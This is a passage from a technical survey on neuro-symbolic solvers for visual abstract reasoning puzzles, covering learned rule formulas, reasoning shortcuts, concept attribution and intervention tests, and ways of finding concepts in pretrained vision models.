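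NVSA, from 2023, speeds up the search for rules by representing numbers as long vectors. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of vector, with 1,024 entries in four blocks. Each block contains a single 1, whose position encodes the number. If the 1 is at position 7 for the number one, it is at 14 for two and 21 for three. An operation called binding adds the positions, so binding two and three gives position 35, which stands for five. Unbinding subtracts them. A weighted sum of several vectors can represent an uncertain value.

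Rules then become sums. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the values in the top row, and *x* and *y* the first two values in the bottom row. The missing value is:

- *x* + *y* for arithmetic,
- *y* + (*y* − *x*) for a progression,
- (*a* + *b* + *c*) − (*x* + *y*) for distribution of three. If the top row is 1, 2, 4 and the bottom row starts with 4, 1, the answer is 7 − 5 = 2.

NVSA's designers wrote these formulas by hand, but Learn-VRF, which Hersche and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns them. It starts from a template with three terms to add and three to subtract, and training decides which panel's value goes in each place. A later solver, ARLC, has a template with twelve places and only 480 learned parameters. *Towards Learning to Reason* compares it with language models. Learn-VRF and ARLC use the same formulas for every attribute, so a rule learned for size is available for colour too. When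 training left out a combination of rule and attribute, Learn-VRF still solved at least 98.8% of the puzzles that used it.

The designers supply different amounts of knowledge in advance:

| Solver | Supplied about attributes | Supplied about rules |
|---|---|---|
| PrAE | The list of attributes | The list of rules, and labels for the training puzzles |
| ALANS | A fixed way to describe a scene | An algebraic form for rules |
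| NVSA | The list of attributes | Complete formulas |
| Learn-VRF | The true values in every panel | A template with six places and the number of rules |
| ARLC | The true values in every panel | A template with twelve places and the number of rules |
| SLOT-DWN | Nothing | Nothing |

When one of the first five solvers explains a choice by colour, its designers supplied that concept, so the explanation doesn't show that a network could have discovered it. The same is true of an encoder trained on labels.

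### A worked case

A simplified example illustrates the principle behind PrAE. Each shape is white, grey or black, and the encoder gives the true colour a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. The top row of the matrix is all grey and the middle row all black. The bottom row should be all white, but its third shape is black.

The probability that a row has constant colour is the probability that all three panels are white, plus the probabilities that all are grey and that all are black. For the bottom row, this is

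(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.043.

A progression from white through grey to black has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.041, so the bottom row alone fits the two rules about equally well. The two rows above it each have a probability of 0.729 under constancy and 0.002 under progression. If both rules are equally likely beforehand, these two rows make constancy about 100,000 times more probable than progression.

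To find the panel that lowers the probability of constancy, one can leave out each panel of the bottom row in turn. Suppose the three shapes are all small and the encoder is just as accurate for size, which also has three possible values:

| Attribute | All three panels | Without the first | Without the second | Without the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.815 |
| Size | 0.729 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

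The colour rule holds only when the third panel is left out, so the explanation is that this panel breaks constancy in colour. The size row shows how much the probability rises when a panel that follows the rule is left out.

Probabilities can also show that the encoder's classification is uncertain. If the encoder gave the third shape a probability of 0.5 for white and 0.5 for black, constancy would score 0.41 instead of 0.043. A moderate drop like this is a reason to examine the image again before reporting a violation.

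These solvers normally complete a matrix, and leaving out panels is an addition to that task. ARLC predicts only the last panel of each row. A mismatch in that panel can identify the row and the attribute, but the fault might lie in one of the earlier panels that ARLC used for the prediction.

### Accuracy and the comparison with language models

The next table gives accuracy on I-RAVEN, where guessing would score 12.5%. SCL, the Scattering Compositional Learner, has no explicit rules.

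| Solver | Single object (%) | Average of all seven layouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PrAE | 83.8 | 71.1 |
| NVSA | 99.8 | 88.1 |
| Learn-VRF | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| ARLC, learned rules | 98.4 | – |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 99.6 | – |
| SCL | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | – |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | – |

PrAE is much less accurate than SCL, but the other explicit solvers are at most slightly less accurate. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Learn-VRF, ARLC and the two language models receive the true attribute values as numbers, while PrAE and NVSA estimate them with neural front ends. A later run of Learn-VRF with ten different seeds averaged 97.7% on single objects, so differences of a point or two mean little.

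The language model tests provide some evidence that separating attributes helps with reasoning too. GPT-4 predicted the missing panel correctly in 74.8% of puzzles when the prompt listed all the attributes, and in 91.4% when the researchers asked about one attribute at a time. Taking the majority of seven answers raised this to 93.2%. Most of the remaining errors involved arithmetic rules, for which GPT-4 predicted the right value 73.6% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for the other rules.

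In the ARLC study, Hersche and colleagues also made larger puzzles, with ten columns and values up to 1,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the arithmetic rules fell to 8.4% and Llama-3's to 0.4%. ARLC averaged 95.3% with learned rules, but its accuracy on whole puzzles was 82.8%. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from 2024. The researchers left newer reasoning models to a separate study, so these results are weak evidence of how language models perform in 2026. ARLC also learned from puzzles of this kind, whereas the language models are general tools.

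### How transparent the rules are

Hersche and colleagues describe Learn-VRF as transparent because one can read the formulas it has learned. To do so, they take the panel with the largest weight in each place of the template. Four of the five formulas simplify as follows, with the same letters as before:

| Rule | Formula as learned | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, addition | (*y* + *x* + *x*) − *x* | *x* + *y* |
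| Progression | (*c* + *x* + *y*) − (*y* + *a*) | *x* + *c* − *a* |
| Constant, or distribution of three in one order | (*y* + *a* + *x*) − (*b* + *y*) | *x* + *a* − *b* |
| Constant, or distribution of three in another order | *y* + *b* − *a*, plus a term that cancels | *y* + *b* − *a* |

This is far more informative than a single score, and it reveals a weakness that accuracy would not. In the third formula, *y* cancels out, so a wrong colour in the middle of the bottom row has no effect on the prediction for the last panel. Similarly, the fourth formula does not depend on *x*. A wrong value for *a*, however, affects predictions for a row whose panels may all be correct. Anyone using these formulas to locate a violation would need to check which panels each one depends on.

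The formulas can leave out part of the calculation, because each place in the template holds a weighted mixture of panels and the formula keeps only the one with the largest weight. This is accurate only if that weight is close to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula would omit a large part of the calculation. Learn-VRF's more accurate version also blends the predictions of all its rules. One could test the formulas by substituting them for the learned mixtures and counting how many answers change.

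The template also restricts which rules the solver can express. In grids of several objects, the positions follow logical rules that sums can't represent. Learn-VRF still answered 73.5% of the 2×2 grids correctly, well above chance. For some of these puzzles, a formula that accurately describes the solver's calculation would differ from the rule the puzzle's maker used.

The letters stand for colours or sizes only because Learn-VRF received the true values. If a network has to extract the values from images, a readable rule may use mislabelled concepts.

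### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a solver has two concepts, named "colour" and "size", and a hand-written rule that a panel is odd if it differs from the others in either one. Its training data identify the odd panel but not the attribute that makes it odd. The network could store size under "colour" and colour under "size" and still choose the right panel every time. Shown a black shape among white ones, it would pick the black shape but report a violation in size.

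Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a term from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). The solver applies the intended rule, unlike in the shortcuts discussed so far, but applies it to concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. The explanation can be faithful in that the concept called "size" did determine the choice, but a reader who takes the name literally will be wrong about which attribute the solver used.

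*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible without matching the true concepts. In its example, a car must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still make the car stop every time. The mistake becomes dangerous if the same concepts later guide an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights.

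*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. Puzzle rules usually treat colour and size alike, and this symmetry permits the swap above. A second symmetry comes from reversing the order of the greys, so that white counts as black. The reversal preserves constancy and distribution of three, and turns an increasing progression into a decreasing one. Arithmetic rules break this second symmetry because the reversed values no longer satisfy the sum.

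Marconato and colleagues tested how often solvers learn reasoning shortcuts, which produce correct answers from unintended concepts. In one task, the answer is whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Four of the eight possible bit patterns share each answer, so a network can replace each pattern with any of four and still be right. That allows 4⁸, or 65,536, ways to assign the concepts, only one of which is intended. The researchers trained three kinds of solver until each had 30 nearly perfect runs, and every run had learned a shortcut. In a second task, adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of runs had learned one, even though the training set covered every pair of digits.

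Forcing each concept to depend only on its own true bit or digit removed the shortcuts from both tasks. But this required more than separating the concepts in the usual sense, because three separate networks could each represent one bit and still invert two of the three, which leaves the answer unchanged. A single network shared by all three bits can't invert only two of them. Marconato and colleagues suggest sharing a network this way, which suits bits or digits because they all look alike. Colour and size can't share a network as simply. The usual disentanglement scores also don't penalise swapped names.

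### Remedies

Shortcuts returned when the training set covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. All the solvers in the next table use the same network for both digits. The table gives their F1 scores for the sums and for the individual digits, first without further remedies and then with three combined: training the network to reconstruct the image, encouraging it to use all the digit values equally often, and labelling some of the digits.

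| Solver | Sums, no remedy | Digits, no remedy | Sums, three remedies | Digits, three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The Semantic Loss solver adds almost perfectly while misreading almost every digit, so readers can't tell from its accuracy that its explanations are wrong. No single remedy fixed the problem for any of the three solvers, and even combining the remedies left Semantic Loss with poor concepts.

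Training on a second task can be more effective. In another experiment with a few pairs of digits, Semantic Loss had a digit score of 0.0 after training on addition alone, but 99.8 after training on both addition and multiplication. Labels also raised DeepProbLog's concept score on photographs of driving scenes from 39.4 to 60.5, but lowered its score for driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2.

How to fix a puzzle solver depends on the error it makes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes networks that satisfy the rules trivially from those that satisfy them with the wrong concepts. An encoder that labels every shape white is of the first kind, since colour is then constant in every row. Training the encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the image discourages this, because the decoder needs the real colours. Reconstruction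 does not prevent swapped names, since a decoder can draw the image just as well from a colour stored under "size".

Fixing swapped names requires information that distinguishes the attributes, such as the rule labels that RAISE uses or a few labelled panels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes finding effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem. For generated puzzles, labels are easy to obtain. The pairs used to test an encoder for mixed codes differ in only one attribute, so they will also reveal swapped names. A panel known to be white will show whether the order of the greys is reversed.

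## Testing an explanation by attribution and intervention

Many solvers give each panel a single violation score and choose the panel with the highest score. They produce no error table or readable formula, so finding out why they chose a panel requires experiments on them. Attribution divides the score among the panel's concepts, while intervention changes a concept to see whether the solver still chooses the panel.

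In what follows, *F* is the suspect panel's violation score as a function of that panel's concepts. The other panels stay the same.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which *F* changes when a code changes slightly. It can miss a violation completely, as an example adapted from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows. Let *x* be the distance between the panel's colour and the colour that the rule requires, and suppose the score equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. A panel with *x* = 2 scores 1, but the gradient there is zero, so it attributes none of the violation to colour, even though colour alone caused it.

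Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, a set of reference codes, and moves in a straight line to the panel's actual codes. If *x*ᵢ is the actual value of code *i* and *x*′ᵢ its baseline value, the attribution is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × the average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line.

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5 and colour's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the panel's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate the average.

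For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues apply the method to pixels and suggest a black image as the baseline. With this baseline, the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so in a puzzle, a black shape in a row of white ones gets no attribution even though its colour breaks the rule. Changing the baseline would fix that, but a map of pixels still couldn't distinguish colour from size, because the same pixels show both. Attributing the score to concepts avoids this problem if the encoder separates the concepts from each other.

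### Shapley values over concepts

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint cost or profit among the players. Here the players are concepts. A concept is "on" when it has its actual value and "off" when it has its baseline value. Let *v*(*S*) be the violation score when only the concepts in the set *S* are on, and let *n* be the number of concepts. The Shapley value of concept *i* is

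Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average amount by which the score rises when concept *i* comes on, over all the orders in which one could turn on the concepts.

Suppose that the violation score is 0 with neither concept on, 0.5 with colour alone, 0.1 with size alone and 0.9 with both:

| Order | Colour adds | Size adds |
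|---|---|---|
| Colour, then size | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Size, then colour | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Colour gets a Shapley value of 0.65 and size gets 0.25, which add up to 0.9. Together, the two concepts raise the score by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this surplus equally, so 0.15 of size's 0.25 comes from its joint effect with colour.

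The same shares can also describe very different solvers. Colour and size both get 0.45 whether each is enough on its own to raise the score to 0.9 or neither has any effect without the other. With few concepts, it is better to report every *v*(*S*) along with the shares. Three concepts require only eight scores and ten codes require 1,024, but an image of 100 × 100 pixels has far too many combinations to try.

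Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Suppose the violation score is the smaller of two deviations, 1 in colour and 3 in size, and both are 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score of 1 to colour, because colour is the smaller deviation all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

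ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also uses Shapley values over concepts, but for a different purpose. It takes a score for how well a set of concepts accounts for a model's predictions in general and divides it among those concepts. It can show that colour matters to a solver overall, but not why the solver chose one particular panel. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adapts the usual pixel attribution methods to the concept values of a single image, which is closer to what we need to explain an answer to a puzzle.

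### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the rules require a white, large shape, with a code of 1 for each attribute. The actual shape is black (−1) and large (1), and the violation score is the sum of the two codes' distances from their required values. The panel scores 2. Its attributions depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The required panel (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
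| An average panel (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The average panel is grey and medium-sized, so it breaks both rules. The actual panel is worse than the average one in colour but better in size, so the two attributions cancel out. The required panel is a more natural baseline. RAISE can predict its codes, and for other solvers one can draw the panel from the maker's record and encode it.

However, using the required panel as the baseline can hide a shortcut. If the puzzle's maker changed only the colour, the required and actual panels have the same size, so size receives no attribution. A solver that always picks the smallest shape gives both panels the same score, so every attribution is zero. This shows that the colour explanation is wrong, but finding out what the solver used instead requires baselines that also differ in other attributes, such as panels from other puzzles.

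### When concepts depend on each other

Many baselines are possible, so one has to decide how to choose values for the concepts that are off. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes a random baseline, which draws these values without regard to the concepts that are on, from a conditional baseline, which draws only values consistent with them. It also lists an interventional baseline, which follows the causal links between the concepts.

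The difference matters when attributes are correlated. Suppose a solver ignores colour and gives a panel a score of 1 if its shape is small and 0 if it is large. Half of all shapes are small, but 90% of black shapes are. The scores and shares for a small black shape are:

| Baseline | Neither on | Colour on | Size on | Both on | Colour's share | Size's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
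| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The conditional version gives colour 40% of the credit because black shapes are usually small, although the solver never uses colour. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of the measurements, but the conditional method still assigned non-zero attributions to all seven.

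Latent codes raise a further difficulty because they are continuous. If no other panel has exactly the same colour code or size code, fixing either one leaves only the panel itself in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets an equal share, whatever the model does. One can include panels with similar codes, but the shares then depend on how similar the codes have to be.

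*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the conditional version as standard. This version avoids implausible combinations. A random baseline may give the solver a large black shape when it has only seen small ones, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected early on that such inputs could distort Shapley values. But the conditional version can credit a concept that the solver ignores, which a faithful explanation shouldn't do, so the random version seems preferable here. If the maker samples the attributes independently and the codes reflect this, the choice makes little difference.

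### Comparing with an untrained solver

An attribution method can produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. One replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains a new model on randomly shuffled labels. In both cases, the attributions should change considerably.

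The researchers tested whether methods that mark the important pixels in an image give different results when the network's weights are randomized. Plain gradients passed the test. The pictures from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

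With random weights in several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of the pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input itself can dominate the result.

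The same thing can happen with concepts. Suppose the faulty panel's colour code is 2 above the baseline and its size code is 0.1 above. An untrained solver might have average gradients of 0.3 for colour and −0.3 for size, which give attributions of 0.6 and −0.03. Colour has the larger attribution, so the explanation correctly identifies colour as the violated attribute even though the solver has learned nothing. Reports of how often attribution identifies the right attribute should therefore include the same figure for several untrained solvers.

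*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. When images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random models. The results also depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP produced maps before and after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized. The two sets of maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but a structural similarity between 0.45 and 0.56.

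*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. An attribution may depend on the solver's weights and still assign most of the credit to the wrong concept.

### The intervention test

Interventions test the solver's choice directly. Suppose a solver has chosen the right panel in a nine-panel puzzle, and the explanation is that its colour breaks the rule. One can test this as follows:

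1. Encode all the panels and record the solver's scores and its choice.
2. Replace the suspect panel's colour code with the value that the rule predicts. The violation should disappear, and the solver should stop choosing the panel.
3. As a control, restore the original colour code and replace the panel's size code. The violation should remain, and the solver should still choose the panel.
4. Repair the suspect panel's colour again and put the faulty colour code into a sound panel where it breaks the rule. The solver should now choose that panel.
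5. Restore everything, then change a randomly selected code in the suspect panel by about as much as the colour code changed in step 2.
6. Repeat over many puzzles. Count how often each edit changes the choice, and compare the colour edits with the random ones.

If a concept consists of several codes, each step should replace all of them at once. The repair in step 4 is necessary because the puzzle would otherwise have two faulty panels, and either would be a reasonable choice.

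Even a perfect explanation may score below 100% in step 2, because a solver that must choose a panel will still choose one after the puzzle is repaired. If it guesses at random among nine panels, it will pick the same one again one time in nine, so its choice will change only about 89% of the time. It therefore helps to check the panel's violation score too, which should fall to the usual level for a panel that follows the rules, whichever panel the solver chooses.

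The next table gives the expected results for a panel that is wrongly black and also has the smallest shape. The solvers in the last column choose a panel if it has either fault.

| Edit | Uses the colour rule | Picks the smallest shape | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the colour | Choice changes | No change | No change |
| Enlarge the shape | No change | Choice changes | No change |
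| Do both | Choice changes | Choice changes | Choice changes |
| Repair the colour and make a sound panel black | New panel chosen | No change | Tie |

Every puzzle gets both a colour edit and a random edit, so the comparison can focus on the puzzles where only one of them changed the choice. If there are 20 such puzzles, the colour edit should be the one that changed the choice in at least 15. If both edits were equally likely to be the one, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

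### Why random codes are not enough

Replacing a concept's code with a random one can make a solver look more dependent on that concept than it is. *CALR* (2026) reports a clear example outside puzzles, in a system that passes its intermediate reasoning to an answer model as vectors. Deleting or randomising the vectors reduced accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but accuracy was 0.42 with vectors from a different problem and 0.43 with one constant replacement. The answer model needed vectors like those it normally receives, but their specific content hardly affected accuracy.

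Anyone who tested this system only with random vectors would conclude that it depended on its intermediate reasoning. A puzzle test should therefore use replacement codes from real panels as well as random ones.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) takes the same precaution by counting a model as relying on its intermediate vectors only if the model is significantly more accurate in ordinary operation than under every kind of replacement. For one model, setting the vectors to zero lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and skipping them lowered it by 2.2, both statistically significant. Replacing them with vectors from a random part of the image raised accuracy by 1.3 points, so the model failed the test.

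### Checking that the code deserves its name

The intervention test can show that a solver used the code called "colour", but not that this code represents only colour. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, developed a score for this, the interventional robustness score (IRS). It measures how far a code can move when the attribute it is supposed to represent stays the same. For a colour code, the calculation is:

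1. For each colour, find the code's average over all panels of that colour.
2. Vary every other attribute and record the code's largest distance from that average.
3. Average these largest distances over the colours, giving common colours more weight.
4. Divide by the code's largest distance from its overall average when everything varies, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means that no other attribute affects the code, and 0 means that the code has no robustness. The leaky colour code from before was 0 for black shapes, 0.95 for large white ones and 0.85 for small white ones. If all four combinations of colour and size are equally common, the code's largest distance from its average for each colour is 0 for black and 0.05 for white, which averages 0.025. The code's overall average is 0.45, and it can be up to 0.5 away from that, so the IRS is 1 − 0.025/0.5 = 0.95. If brightness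 and size each take the values −1 and 1, encoder B's mixed codes score only 0.5.

Suter and colleagues compared five training methods on images of simple shapes, with ten codes for each model. The table also gives Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and DCI Disentanglement.

| Method | IRS | DCI | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
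| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

β-TCVAE is best on IRS and worst on DCI, partly because it had few active codes and the two scores treat inactive codes differently. The researchers used the settings from the original publications without further tuning, so the table is poor evidence about which method is best.

The results for individual codes are more useful. One DIP-VAE code gave a lot of information about a shape's size and ranked in the top 18% on DCI but in the bottom 4% on IRS. Changing the shape's position or orientation could shift the code considerably even when its size stayed the same. In a puzzle, a shape that had only moved might therefore seem to break a rule about size.

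The IRS is well suited to finding such cases because it uses the largest shift instead of the average. It also allows for attributes that are correlated in the data, as long as changing one doesn't change another. But it tests only the encoder. A solver may not use a robust code, or may rely on the small leak in a code that scores 0.95.

### How interventions go wrong

An edit can produce codes that the solver never saw in training. Suppose two codes store the sine and cosine of a shape's orientation. Rotating the shape from 0 to 90 degrees should change the codes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Changing only the sine gives (1, 1), which doesn't correspond to any angle. Editing a concept stored in a single code can cause the same problem if, for example, the repaired panel combines a colour and a size that never occurred together.

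*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common kinds of intervention take a network's representations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But an unnatural representation can also activate "hidden pathways", which produce the expected behaviour in a way the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to recognise because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

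A solver might give low violation scores to any unfamiliar panel. Repairing the colour would then seem to work only because the edited codes were unfamiliar. A good check is to replace black with another wrong colour, such as grey in a white row. If the solver stops choosing the grey panel too, the successful repair is weak evidence that it uses the colour rule. Another warning sign is that random edits often change the solver's choice.

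One can also measure how unusual the edited codes are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for a language model and found that its edits changed the length of the activation vectors by factors of 0.91 to 1.10, within the normal range of 0.90 to 1.11 between examples. For puzzles, one could compare the distance from the edited panel to its nearest real panel with the usual distance between neighbouring panels.

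A different problem appears when one decodes the edited codes into an image and encodes that image again. Suppose the edit changes the colour code to 1 and leaves the size code at 0.5, but encoding the new image gives 1 for colour and 0.7 for size. The decoder and encoder are inconsistent for this edit. If the solver changes its choice when given the new image, size may be the reason. Signs of this problem are that the solver's results differ between edited codes and decoded images, and that codes the edit should have left alone change. Unfamiliar combinations need particular care, as with the squares that Montero and colleagues' models drew as ellipses.

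With a puzzle generator, one can redraw the panel in the right colour and encode the new drawing, without using the decoder. If redrawing the panel changes the solver's choice but replacing its colour code doesn't, colour information may be leaking into another code that the solver uses.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also edits the input instead of the model's internal concepts, so it can apply the same edits to independently trained detectors. This would be convenient for comparing puzzle solvers whose encoders have different codes, but an edited image can't show which code carried the information.

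The third difficulty is that two concepts, such as colour and size, may each be enough to sustain the choice. Repairing only the colour then has no effect because the size still marks the panel as odd, and repairing only the size has no effect because the colour still does. Someone who saw just one of these results might conclude that the solver ignores that concept. If both single edits fail but the joint edit works, this problem is present. Ten codes form only 45 pairs, so testing them all is practical.

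*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using intermediate vectors. Replacing the vectors changed one model's accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, whether the replacements came from a blank image, another example or noise. The model could still use the original image and question to answer. A puzzle solver that receives both the concepts and the original images could also answer without using the concepts.

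### Published tests of concept explanations

A limited search found no study that applies attribution or intervention tests to learned concepts in matrix or odd-one-out puzzles. Shi and colleagues support their explanation with prediction errors and don't report either kind of test for RAISE.

The closest published experiment is in *Vis2State* (2026), which represents a visual puzzle as a symbolic state and uses a program to compute the answer from it. The experiment used 200 questions from each of two puzzle collections, AlgoPuzzleVQA and PuzzleVQA, all of which the system had answered correctly. The researchers then edited the states without changing the programs:

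| Edit | AlgoPuzzleVQA, correct | PuzzleVQA, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the right answer | 196 of 200 | 187 of 200 |
| Keeps the right answer | 200 of 200 | 197 of 200 |

These edits correspond roughly to the repair and the control in the procedure above. The results are good evidence that the programs respond appropriately to the states. But a symbolic state has exact, named values, so the test avoids the problems of leaky codes and unnatural edits. A solver with learned concepts would probably do worse on it.

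Most other recent tests of concept explanations concern language models or ordinary images. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes concepts in questions for a language model and estimates how much each change affects the answer. It then correlates these effects with how often the model's explanations cite the same concepts as influences. One could test puzzle explanations similarly, by checking whether replacing the concepts with the largest attributions changes the most choices.

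*LIBERTy* (2026) builds its test cases from explicit causal models, so that a change in one concept also changes whatever depends on it. It tested many explanation methods on five language models and found substantial room for improvement. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masked parts of images to test concept explanations and found that faithfulness varied considerably between concepts. A puzzle study should therefore report faithfulness separately for each concept, as it should for disentanglement.

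*FACE* (2025) uses a test that suits explanations with several concepts. The test removes the concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls, then adds them back to an empty representation and measures how quickly accuracy recovers. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall and recover quickly. The empty representation may be unlike anything in the training data, so the objection to unnatural codes applies to this test too.

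In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build an image classifier in which one can trace each concept's contribution to the output, instead of explaining a finished model from outside. A puzzle solver built this way might not need estimated attributions, but someone would still have to check what each concept represents.

These tests don't all measure the same thing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight criteria and argues that the idea of faithfulness leaves important choices open, so reasonable criteria can disagree. The Shapley example illustrates this. Resetting colour to its baseline lowers the score by 0.8, resetting size lowers it by 0.4, and resetting both lowers it by 0.9. An explanation that assigns 0.8 to colour and 0.4 to size matches the single resets exactly, while the Shapley values, 0.65 and 0.25,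 do not. But faithfulness correlation, another criterion, correlates the drop for each set of concepts with the sum of their attributions. Over these three resets, the Shapley values have the higher correlation, 0.98 against 0.94.

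## Finding concepts inside large pretrained models

Testing an explanation by changing a concept requires knowing which codes represent that concept. A puzzle encoder has about ten latent codes, so a person can examine them all. A large pretrained vision model has hundreds of codes for every small patch of an image, and its training does not reward it for representing colour and size separately. One code often responds to several unrelated things.

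Concepts may still be present when individual codes mix them. Encoder B mixes brightness and size in both of its codes, but brightness has its own direction in the space of codes, the diagonal along which both codes rise together. In a large model, too, a concept is usually a direction, or a subspace made of several directions. Researchers look for these directions after training, mainly with linear probes, sparse autoencoders or distributed alignment search.

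### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a model's codes. To find colour, for example:

1. Run the model on images with known colours and save the vector of codes, *h*, from one layer.
2. Without changing the model, fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that *Wh* + *b* gives the right colour the highest score.
3. Measure the accuracy on new images.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

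Each row of *W* is a direction, such as the one along which the score for "black" rises fastest.

Probes take little compute, but they find only attributes that someone has labelled. A successful probe shows that information about an attribute is available in the model, but not that the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe the usual design:

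1. Collect the pretrained model's vectors, *x*, for many images.
2. Convert each vector into a longer list of codes, *z* = σ(*W*(*x* − *b*)). The function σ sets most codes to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few.
3. Rebuild the vector as *Vz* + *b*. Each column of *V* is a direction, and its code determines how much of that direction to add.
4. Train *W*, *V* and *b* to rebuild the vectors accurately with few active codes.

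Sparsity can help find meaningful directions. Suppose that a black shape adds (0.71, 0.71) to the model's vector, a striped one adds (0.71, −0.71), and most shapes are neither. Representing a plain black shape along the original axes takes two values of 0.71, which add up to about 1.4, while a code along the diagonal takes a single value of 1. A penalty on the sum of the codes therefore favours the diagonals, which are the directions for "black" and "striped". This doesn't work as well for size, because every shape has a size and a code for it would rarely be zero.

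The codes can also fail to match concepts. The concept "black" might split into one code for large black shapes and another for small ones. If black shapes are usually small, "black" and "small" might merge into a single code.

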